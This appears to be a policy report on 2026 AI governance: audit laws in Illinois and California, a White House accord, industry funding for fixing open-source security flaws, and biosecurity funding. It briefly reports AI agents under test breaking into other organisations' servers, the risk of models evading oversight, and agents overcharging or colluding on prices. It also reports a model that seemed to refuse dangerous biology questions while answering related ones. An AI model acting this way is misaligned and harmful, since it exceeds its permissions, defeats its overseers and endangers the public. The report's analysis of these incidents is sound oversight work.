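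The lobbying record suggests that some of these motives are real. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill throughout its passage, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, and it passed the state House 110 to 0. Late amendments addressed some concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying what auditors must be qualified to do and how they must protect confidential material. If audits were only a burden to frontier developers, these two companies would probably have opposed the bill.

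The timing of the companies' support for the bill is a reason to treat it with caution. They backed it in the spring, before the summer's break-ins showed how embarrassing an honest report could be. They may also have expected to pass the audits easily. A cynical explanation is that large companies like rules their smaller rivals can't afford, but that doesn't fit this act well, because the audit applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

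Opposition came mostly from trade associations. TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make very subjective judgements about safety without national standards. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) opposed the California bill on registering auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists other industry groups against the bill, and a privacy group and a transparency coalition in favour. So the industry did not have a single view, and a trade association's opposition is a poor guide to what the leading developers want.

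### Five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who examines whom | Who pays | Who sees the result | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors chosen by large developers examine them yearly from 2028 | The developer | The state and the public, with redactions | Fines of up to $1M, then $3M |
| California SB 813 | State-approved verifiers examine developers that volunteer | Usually the developer, at market rates | The act does not require publication | None for the developer, but a verifier can lose its approval |
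| California AB 1405 | The state oversees the auditors, from 2029 | Auditors, through registration fees | Anyone can consult the register | Removal from the register |
| White House accord | External auditors examine the six signatories | The company | A committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside Anthropic and OpenAI examine them | No law settles this | No law settles this | No legal penalty |

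Illinois requires audits of developers. Latham & Watkins say that California and New York have no equivalent, although NPR Illinois reports that New York required a single audit when a developer first became large enough to qualify. In Illinois, the developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can require that they be read on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions and must explain them. The audit rules entitle even the attorney general only to a redacted copy.

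The audit checks whether the developer has followed the act's rules on safety frameworks, but those rules let each company set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe its own precautions. If a company promises to monitor every test agent and monitors only half of them, the auditor should report it, and the attorney general can seek a fine. A company that promises less can pass with the same monitoring. Fines for broken promises therefore give companies a reason to promise little, unless customers and journalists read the frameworks and compare them.

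Even so, such an audit could have helped in the Medicare case. An Illinois framework has to cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades its oversight. An auditor who asked how OpenAI would notice a test agent entering someone else's server might have exposed the gap before June. But a checklist that covers the subject in one line might not prompt an auditor to ask that question.

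Two California bills regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency must decide by January 2028 how it will approve "independent verification organizations", with advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), people will be able to report auditor misconduct on the register's website.

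The two states' laws would complement each other, since Illinois's creates demand for auditors and California's provides a way to check them. But the first Illinois audits could start a year before California's register opens. By early December 2026, none of the three laws was in force. California's SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, as Senator McNerney's office noted when the governor signed it. The Illinois act takes effect the same day, although some duties, such as the audit, start later.

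The White House accord is moving faster but requires less. Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. The accord says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no legal duties now.

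The accord originally had no deadlines, but officials met the companies on 3 December and announced some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim for their board committees to meet by the end of January to review compliance. If they keep to these dates, the accord will produce external audits a year before Illinois can require one, which counts in favour of voluntary agreements.

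A board committee is a reasonable audience for some findings, because directors can dismiss a chief executive and have a duty to protect the company from expensive mistakes like the one at Hugging Face. They have much less reason to act on a finding that the company's agents overcharge other people's customers. The federal government's plans are still unclear. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says a new federal task force, announced on 4 October, will report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or around the start of February.

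Embedded evaluators could see more than any of these auditors. A yearly auditor reads records after the event, whereas an evaluator working inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack could have questioned the decision to continue the test after a security alert. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman had pledged to do the same at OpenAI.

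How useful this is depends on the terms. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI, for example, did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training. An embedded evaluator would need the right to choose what to examine and to publish findings the company dislikes. Another difficulty is that people who share an office with a team for months tend to see things its way.

### Who pays the examiner

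An auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to please that company. Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result, and Illinois also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. These rules don't address the most ordinary source of pressure, which is that a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year. Delaney and colleagues raised the same worry about firms that write safety tests.

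Lawmakers borrowed a good deal from financial auditing. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, California exempts licensed accountants from some of its new rules, and the Illinois bill's House sponsor told colleagues that both large accounting firms and small specialist firms could do the work. But a large accounting firm has thousands of clients, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. A specialist firm with three such clients would lose about a third of its income if one left. Financial auditors can also point to detailed accounting rules when a client objects to a finding. AI auditors have few such rules so far, as TechNet complained.

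The prospect of a job with the developer also puts pressure on auditors. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company until 12 months after they had audited it. The final version forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who wants to work for the developer can therefore apply as soon as the report is finished, and so has an incentive to leave a good impression.

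If a government pays for an audit, the developer can't dismiss the auditor, but the funding could be cut in any budget. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an official estimate that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year for registering auditors and handling complaints, not including the audits themselves. A government may also be lenient with companies that it sees as national champions or that supply its departments.

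Illinois offers a way around the budget problem. Its bill, as the Senate passed it, makes large developers share the cost of administering the act. Even if that cost reached $10 million a year and only five developers shared it, each would pay $2 million, or 0.4% of the revenue at which the audit requirement begins. The state could use the same kind of charge to pay auditors it chose itself. The act doesn't do this, and the state would have to choose well among firms with hardly any track record. This still seems the most promising of the available designs, because developers would pay for audits without choosing the auditors, and taxpayers would pay very little.

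Philanthropists have no product to protect, although some own shares in AI companies. Their larger problem is that they can't make a developer open its records, so an evaluator they fund still has to stay on good terms with the company. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded but has the same weakness.

Donations might do more good if they paid for the standards that auditors will use. A good method for checking whether a company monitors its test agents would help every auditor, so no single audit firm has much incentive to develop and publish one. California's working groups will discuss such standards until 2028. Companies can send salaried engineers to every meeting, while an academic or a small non-profit may have to drop out. A modest grant could let them keep attending.

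### Harm from several owners' agents

None of these arrangements deals specifically with harm that arises between different owners' agents. The accord covers each company's control of its own models. California's verifiers will assess "an AI system or model", and an Illinois auditor examines one developer's compliance. An auditor could pass all six of the accord's signatories without learning anything about how their agents behave towards each other.

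The Illinois reporting rule comes closest to covering incidents that involve several companies' agents. It applies when a model "materially contributes" to a catastrophe, so a developer can't avoid reporting merely because another company's agent also played a part. But each developer has to report only once it has good reason to believe that a critical incident has occurred. If agents from four companies together brought down a hospital network, each company might see only its own agent sending ordinary-looking requests, and there may be no company that knows enough to have to report.

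The rule does not cover slow or scattered harms. The damage must come from a single incident and involve a kind of conduct the act lists, such as cyberattacks, extortion or theft. If sellers' AI agents kept furniture prices high for years, the harm would not qualify, however much it cost buyers.

The Illinois agency could still help here, because it will receive reports from every frontier developer and from members of the public. A hospital that didn't know whose agents had attacked it could file a report, and officials could look for developers' reports from the same day. At present a report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, so officials would have little to match. When the agency designs the reporting form, it could make matching much easier by asking for the identifiers of any outside agents and systems involved. This would add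 almost no burden for developers, and a shared agent ID of the kind Chan and colleagues propose would give them an identifier to report.

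## Finding and repairing flaws in shared software

Developers can get credit for finding flaws in other people's software, whereas they risk blame if they report a break-in by their own agent. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together promised more than $1.1 billion, nearly all of it as free or subsidised use of models that find and repair software flaws. This is the strongest evidence against critics who say developers underinvest in defensive public goods. But the companies are mostly giving away their own product, and the shortage is now in work that still depends on people, such as checking reports and approving fixes.

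### Heartbleed and the fund that followed

The critics' argument would have fit this field well twelve years earlier. OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. One of its features let a visitor's computer test a connection by sending a short message, stating its length, and asking the server to repeat it. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one letter, claim that it was 64,000 letters long, and receive whatever was stored next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the website's secret keys. Researchers disclosed this flaw, Heartbleed, in April 2014, about two years after the OpenSSL project released the faulty code.

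OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies relied on it. All of them would have gained from a better-funded OpenSSL, but each left the funding to the others. Within weeks of the disclosure, the Linux Foundation persuaded about a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, to pay $100,000 a year each for three years into a new fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. These pledges totaled less than $4 million, which the companies could easily have afforded before the scare.

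The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) took over this work in 2020. Alpha-Omega, a related fund at the Linux Foundation, has made grants to open-source projects for the past four years, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business and a donor to the fund. So the industry already had a club that funded shared software when AI models became good at finding flaws in it.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide

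Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in cash. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of free programs.

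In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access. In August Anthropic set up a separate $35 million fund of credits for open-source security.

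Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old. Another flaw, in video software, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

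OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers the company's main models for ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for more sensitive tasks. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says that 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by 3 September. That day, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. It gives priority to those with little money, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and maintainers of open-source software.

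For open-source projects, OpenAI also runs Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits. The program pays security researchers to check what the models find and to work on repairs with the maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page put the company's support for open source at $17 million in credits and direct help. At the start of November, the page listed 65 projects, 1,885 possible flaws, 661 finished patches and 458 patches that maintainers had accepted.

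Google had started earlier. Its Big Sleep agent, built by Google DeepMind and the Project Zero security team, found a flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. By August 2025, Google had announced 20 more flaws that Big Sleep found in open-source software. CodeMender, which Google DeepMind introduced that October, also writes repairs, and open-source projects had accepted 72 of them in its first six months. Google ran both tools itself, and its researchers checked CodeMender's patches before sending them out. Neither tool came with a public credit fund when Google announced it, so outsiders benefited from the fixes but could not choose what the tools examined.

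### Why developers pay for this defence

A model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so a developer can't sell the capability widely until it has dealt with that danger. In May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. Repairing the most important software before a wide release reduces the damage the release could do, so the developer can release the model sooner.

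Blame would also be easier to assign than in most of the multi-agent cases. If one company released such a model and a wave of break-ins began the following week, people could suspect the model without seeing competitors' logs. This incentive may fade, though. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months. Once attackers can choose between many models, tracing an attack to one developer will be harder, and each developer will gain less from protecting other people's software.

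Security also has paying customers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security at the usual token price. OpenAI sells a competing product, Codex Security. An organisation that builds its security routine around free credits is likely to become a paying customer when they run out. Anthropic published the price it would charge Glasswing partners after the credits ran out on the same day it launched the project.

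Credits cost the giver less than their face value. If, hypothetically, computing made up a fifth of the list price, $100 million in credits would cost Anthropic $20 million. List prices have also fallen. Mythos Preview cost participants $125 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists $40 for a newer, more capable model. A credit fund is therefore hard to compare with a cash grant such as the $10 million multi-agent call.

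Publicity was probably part of what Mythos's developer gained from the model's restricted release, but a marketing stunt would not have required fixing 271 flaws in Firefox. Some people in the field were cynical from the start. Gizmodo quotes Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool cURL, calling the release an "amazingly successful marketing stunt for sure", though cURL later joined Patch the Planet.

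OpenAI's help for small water utilities is harder to explain by sales, since these utilities will never be large customers. OpenAI may hope for goodwill from the American government. It announced the $1 billion eight days after its full report on the Hugging Face break-in, so it may instead want to repair its reputation. Its staff may also think that somebody should protect the water supply. This case contradicts the broad claim that frontier developers won't pay for defence, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that they pay where the private return is high.

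### Where the repairs pile up

One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, so a fake bank site would look genuine. Someone had to reproduce the flaw to confirm it was real, then report it to wolfSSL's developers. The developers had to write a fix that broke nothing else and publish a new version. Then everyone who makes or runs a device with wolfSSL in it had to install that version. The last step is urgent because a published fix also shows attackers where to look.

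Finding flaws used to be the slow part. The next table shows the progress of Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches come from a copy of the company's disclosure dashboard that a reader posted to a security mailing list at Openwall (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself, as Anthropic (2026) last updated it.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
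|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not patched (by subtraction) | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. In May Anthropic said so few flaws had been patched partly because the reports were recent. Software companies normally give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and Anthropic expected many patches within that period. That explanation no longer covers much of the backlog. Even if all 629 patches repaired flaws reported before 22 May, 967 of those early reports still had no patch 164 days later. Some of them were probably duplicates or false alarms, because Anthropic had sent most of the early reports without an outside check, at maintainers'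 request.

Work also piles up before the reports go out. By November, six outside security firms had examined 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Maintainers had received reports on only 1,862 of the flaws checked this way. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports directly, without the outside check. Some of the flaws that were checked but not reported are duplicates, or real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because no attacker could reach them. Anthropic says that it and its partners are also holding back many confirmed flaws because they lack the capacity to report them.

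Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, nearly six times as many as they had patched. So the biggest delay that outsiders can measure is between a maintainer learning of a flaw and releasing a fix. Nobody has comparable figures for how many users install the fixes, and Anthropic warns that a patch on its dashboard may not have reached many users.

These numbers come from the company that benefits from them, and security specialists have complained. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) pointed out that almost none of the flaws had a patch and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws, found it odd that Anthropic's public ledger omitted the one flaw with an official identifier in the project's first report. The ledger's November version includes it. The ledger also lists a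 hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the finding now but lets anyone check later that Anthropic did not rewrite it. The hashes make it harder to pass off invented findings, but they can't show how serious the findings are.

Anthropic has also corrected its published totals. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of them, including the number of flaws reported, fell between October and November because many reports were duplicates. The company deserves credit for the correction, but maintainers had already received the duplicates.

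Repairs go much faster when the owner of the code has staff to make them. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used an ordinary Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by then. Anthropic says this is because businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers. A business also bears much of the loss itself if it leaves a flaw unpatched.

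OpenAI's results suggest that sending people along with the reports helps.

| Patch the Planet | August 2026 | Start of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 41 | 65 |
| Possible flaws identified | 858 | 1,885 |
| Patches produced | 263 | 661 |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 143 | 458 |

The August figures come from an earlier copy of the same OpenAI page. By November, maintainers of OpenAI's projects had accepted about seven patches per project, compared with fewer than one in Anthropic's scans. The comparison isn't fair to Anthropic, because OpenAI's projects had volunteered and agreed in advance how the work would run. Accepted patches also may not have been released yet. Still, a volunteer maintainer has much less to do after receiving a tested fix from a paid expert than after receiving a description of a problem.

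### What maintainers face, and who pays them

Open-source projects often have very few developers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announcement cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Many maintainers are volunteers with other jobs, and a flaw in their project can expose thousands of companies that have never paid them.

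AI has added to maintainers' workload by increasing the number of reports they receive, both false and accurate. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to look for flaws and send the maintainer whatever it produces, much of which is wrong. Stenberg's cURL project stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless ones. Accurate reports take even more time because a maintainer has to act on them. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send its reports more slowly.

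Companies that scan the same software also duplicate each other's reports. Akrites, a new industry group, warns on its website that a popular library can have one flaw "described five different ways from five reporters in one week" (quoted in Openwall, 2026). The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June with 19 backers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A shared team is supposed to collect the reports, remove duplicates, help write fixes and return them to each project on its maintainers' terms. Akrites also promises to repair important packages that have no active maintainer. That promise does not help a project whose maintainer is active but overwhelmed, as a contributor to the Openwall list stressed.

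The companies have good reason to pay for Akrites because it solves a problem they have created for one another as well as for maintainers. A bank that uses a software library gains little if five AI companies each find the same flaw and nobody repairs it. Rebecca Rumbul, who runs the Rust Foundation, hopes Akrites will provide full-time paid help and says others have taken maintainers' goodwill "for granted" for too long.

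Cash funding for maintainers remains modest. Anthropic, AWS, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to $12.5 million in grants through Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which the Linux Foundation presented as help for maintainers facing more AI-generated reports. AWS gave $2.5 million. Anthropic's $2.5 million gift at the launch of Glasswing went to the same two bodies, so some of the same money may be counted in both announcements. Divided among the 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November, $12.5 million would be about $18,000 each, which would not pay a developer for long.

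If each of the 4,458 unpatched flaws takes 20 hours of skilled work, and a full-time developer works 1,700 hours a year at a cost of $200,000, clearing the backlog would take one person about 52 years and cost about $10.5 million. This is a rough estimate based on invented figures for the hours per flaw, the working year and the annual cost. The total is roughly a tenth of the face value of Glasswing's launch credits, and small enough for a foundation, a government or a single AI company to pay. Finding the people would be harder, because a stranger needs months to understand a complicated project well enough to repair it safely, and the volunteer who already understands it may not want a second job.

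Maintainers can use credits to have a model sort reports, draft fixes and test them, but credits don't pay for the hours a person spends deciding whether to trust the results. Outside funders would therefore add little by granting more computing power. They would relieve the shortage of maintainers' time by paying existing maintainers so they can work fewer hours elsewhere. They could also pay to have fixes installed, for example by sending technicians to small hospitals that run old software. Pat Opet, chief information security officer of JPMorganChase, wants Akrites to measure its success by how many systems have the fix rather than how many fixes it publishes.

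### The government's competition

The American government paid for automatic repair before the companies offered it on this scale. In August 2023 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) opened the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of the programs, so they knew what a good system should find, and they gave more points for a working repair than for finding a flaw. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated model credits.

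Seven teams received $2 million each for reaching the final. In August 2025 Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits won $3 million and the security firm Theori $1.5 million. According to DARPA, the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and offered repairs for 11 of them. Running the systems cost about $152 per task on average, excluding the years of work on them and the finalists' $22.5 million in prizes.

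The finalists agreed to release their systems as open source. Four did so when DARPA announced the results, and the rest were due to follow. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million to reward teams for putting the tools to use on critical software. Anyone can now run, inspect or improve these systems, unlike Mythos or OpenAI's cyber models. Attackers can use them too, although a tool built to repair code is less useful to them than a model that writes attacks on request. The open systems still depend on commercial language models for much of their reasoning, so they are not a complete public substitute.

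DARPA's competition may have been most valuable for the people it trained. Ten months after winning second prize, Trail of Bits founded Patch the Planet with OpenAI. The firm was a respected security consultancy long before the competition, so the competition doesn't fully explain the partnership, but DARPA had paid several teams to practise the work that the companies needed a year later.

The competition gave maintainers neither time nor a place to send thousands of reports. In July 2026 the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which government agencies, open-source groups and infrastructure companies share and prioritise reports of flaws. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* notes that nothing in the announcement suggests Gold Eagle can make a company fix a flaw. It could still reduce duplicate work if it and Akrites don't become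 two more places where maintainers have to file the same report.

### Who gets the strongest tools

Restricting access to a model keeps its capability from attackers, but it also turns a defence that could protect everyone into a club good, which only members can use. The restriction is easiest to justify when members repair software that everybody uses. If a Glasswing partner fixes an operating system, outsiders who use it are safer too. But a bank that scans its private code protects mainly itself, and a smaller competitor without access becomes the easier target.

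Selective access also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, whereas talent, data and infrastructure used to determine who was ahead. A security firm without access could lose customers to one that has it. This could happen even if neither company acts unfairly, because any developer choosing a few hundred organisations will find it easier to start with those it already knows.

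Many defenders don't have access to the most advanced tools. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them. Glasswing had about 200 members then. Even if only 100,000 needed the tools, Daybreak's 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September would be 2% of that number. Small businesses, independent researchers, and hospitals and utilities in poorer countries are the least likely to get access.

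Foreign users also depend on American policy. During the summer the American government used export controls to suspend access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it first for a set of organisations in the United States. A hospital in Kenya that relied on such a model could lose it overnight through no fault of its own. OpenAI has access partnerships with several governments, including those of Australia, France, Japan and South Korea, and with ENISA, but a small country without such an agreement has nobody to negotiate for it.

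Both companies have tried to widen access without giving everyone an unrestricted model. One method is to release only the model's output. A user of a repair tool built on Mythos 5 gets suggested patches but can't ask the model to write an attack. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar expansion through security firms, whose customers receive protection without direct access to the model. This seems a good compromise for organisations that can afford such products, and it relies less on background checks to separate defenders from attackers.

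Anthropic also opened its verification scheme to more applicants on 6 October, so security teams can now apply instead of waiting for an invitation. The scheme has three levels of access, and Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one of them. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the scheme isn't available on the free plan. Maintainers can apply to a separate programme for open source, and OpenAI's $1 billion is meant for organisations that could not pay. OpenAI wants that money used by early March 2027, but a water utility will need to look for new flaws every year.

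Restricting access to a model protects fewer people as other developers catch up. If attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, keeping a careful but unverified hospital away from Mythos protects nobody. The companies that set the rules are poorly placed to judge when that point has come, because they have a commercial interest in keeping their best product scarce or in selling it too soon. Anthropic suggested at the launch of Glasswing that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be the best home for work on this scale. Such a body could choose which organisations get access by how many people depend on them, and a philanthropist could pay for access for those that no company has a reason to subsidise.

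## Defence against pathogens and the OpenAI Foundation's money

Anthropic and OpenAI can help repair software by giving away access to their models, but most defences against disease also need laboratories, equipment and people. The two companies have still offered mostly model credits for these defences. Much more money could come from the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. It has promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with AI's risks. By late 2026 it had announced only a small part of this spending, and nearly all its wealth depended on the value of OpenAI's shares.

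### What refusals and filters leave open

Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with dangerous biology, and they run filters that block harmful answers. They have private reasons to do so. If somebody released a virus after weeks of advice from a chatbot, investigators would probably identify the developer from the chat records.

These safeguards can fail. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats and tests models from several developers, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On several tests, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then solved a closely related problem, which supplied much the same information.

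Even a model that always refused would protect people only from misuse of that model. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which specialised AI models wrote complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. A fairly small model trained on the right genetic data can design such genomes, so someone could attempt it without using a frontier developer's chatbot.

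Other defences work whichever model an attacker uses. DNA suppliers can check their orders, laboratories can watch for outbreaks, and governments can stockpile masks, clean the air in public buildings and prepare vaccines. Most of these also help against natural diseases. Hindustan Times reports that RAND, a research organisation, thinks no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining several, including restricting access, screening materials and responding to attacks.

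A developer gains something from these outside defences because they make a disaster involving its own model less likely. But its gain is limited, because a company can't lose more than everything it owns. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* attributes tens of millions of excess deaths to Covid-19 over five years. An engineered pandemic could do more damage than any company is worth, so a developer would have reason to ignore part of the harm even if courts could trace all of it.

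### How two of the defences work

Researchers routinely order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If an order matches part of a smallpox gene, for example, a specialist has to find out whether the customer is a vaccine laboratory or someone with no good reason to want it.

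Software can do the comparison, so much of the cost is likely to be staff time. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier gets 10,000 orders a month, the software flags 2% of them, and each flagged order takes an hour of a specialist's time at $80. Checking the flagged orders would cost $16,000 a month, or $1.60 per order received. The supplier could lose far more if customers switch to a competitor that delivers faster because it doesn't check orders. An attacker can switch too, so each careful supplier's spending protects the public much less while a careless one stays in business.

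Early detection costs more. Ordinary monitoring checks for a list of pathogens, and an attacker could engineer one that doesn't match any of them. SecureBio uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material of everything in a sample. Technicians collect wastewater and nasal swabs, prepare the material and run it through a sequencing machine. Software then searches the genetic fragments for signs of something new or engineered, and an AI system helps analyse what the software flags.

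The whole process takes 14 days. The OpenAI Foundation has granted SecureBio $17.2 million to cut this to three days within a year, take nasal swabs in three more cities and check that the system doesn't miss whole classes of virus. If infections doubled every three days, a hypothetical rate, an outbreak would grow almost 13-fold in the 11 days saved.

Most of the improvement in speed requires better logistics, such as moving samples faster and preparing several at once, rather than new research. SecureBio's laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week, but it has run well below that because sequencing supplies are expensive. Unlimited free access to OpenAI's models would not make those supplies cheaper.

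SecureBio expects protecting a whole country to take significantly more money. The Institute for Progress's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes that the US government spend up to $100 million a year, almost six times the Foundation's grant, on a federal detection system. A public warning is close to a pure public good, so it is hard to sell to anyone except a government.

### What the companies have offered

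The companies' largest offer is to a new British laboratory. The lab will be an independent non-profit that uses AI to spot biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced on 24 October that the government would contribute £100 million. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will join research projects.

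*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are contributing credits rather than cash, and that the government has not said over what period it will spend its money. The announcement also did not name a director, site or start date. Credits are useful for designing a vaccine candidate or sorting sequencing data, but the lab will have to pay for its staff, experiments and samples from the public money or from donations. The government says it also wants philanthropists to contribute.

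OpenAI had already begun giving away access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology, in May through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that the company pays for vetted teams to use the model. Two of them, SecureDNA and Fourth Eon, use it for DNA screening, so OpenAI is supporting a defence that would also stop someone who had used a competitor's model. Like the cybersecurity programmes, Rosalind Biodefense introduces OpenAI's product to laboratories and agencies that might later pay for it.

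The company's cash grants in this area appear to be very small. In August it chose 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and resilience from more than 400 applicants and gave them a total of $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). An equal share of the cash would be about $71,000 per project. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* describes the project most directly related to pathogens, an international system for sharing warnings about biological threats from AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, will run it.

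OpenAI has put more into businesses. It led a $15 million investment round for Red Queen Bio, which designs antibody drugs, according to Under30CEO's *Startup Funding News*. It also backed Valthos, a biodefence company that raised $30 million, according to PYMNTS's October 2025 article *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*. Both sums include other investors' money. Investment suits a drug or software product that the company can eventually sell to health services, but it is a poor way to fund free public warnings, which bring in no revenue to repay the investor.

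Philanthropists and governments have put in much more cash.

| Funder and purpose | Sum | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity grants to date | More than $260M | Cash | Given |
| OpenAI Foundation, SecureBio's detection work | $17.2M | Cash | Granted |
| UK government, AI Biosecurity Lab | £100M | Cash | Announced October 2026 |
| UK government, surveillance and countermeasures | £65M | Cash | Announced October 2026 |
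| OpenAI, AI Biosecurity Lab | £100M | Credits and access | Announced October 2026 |
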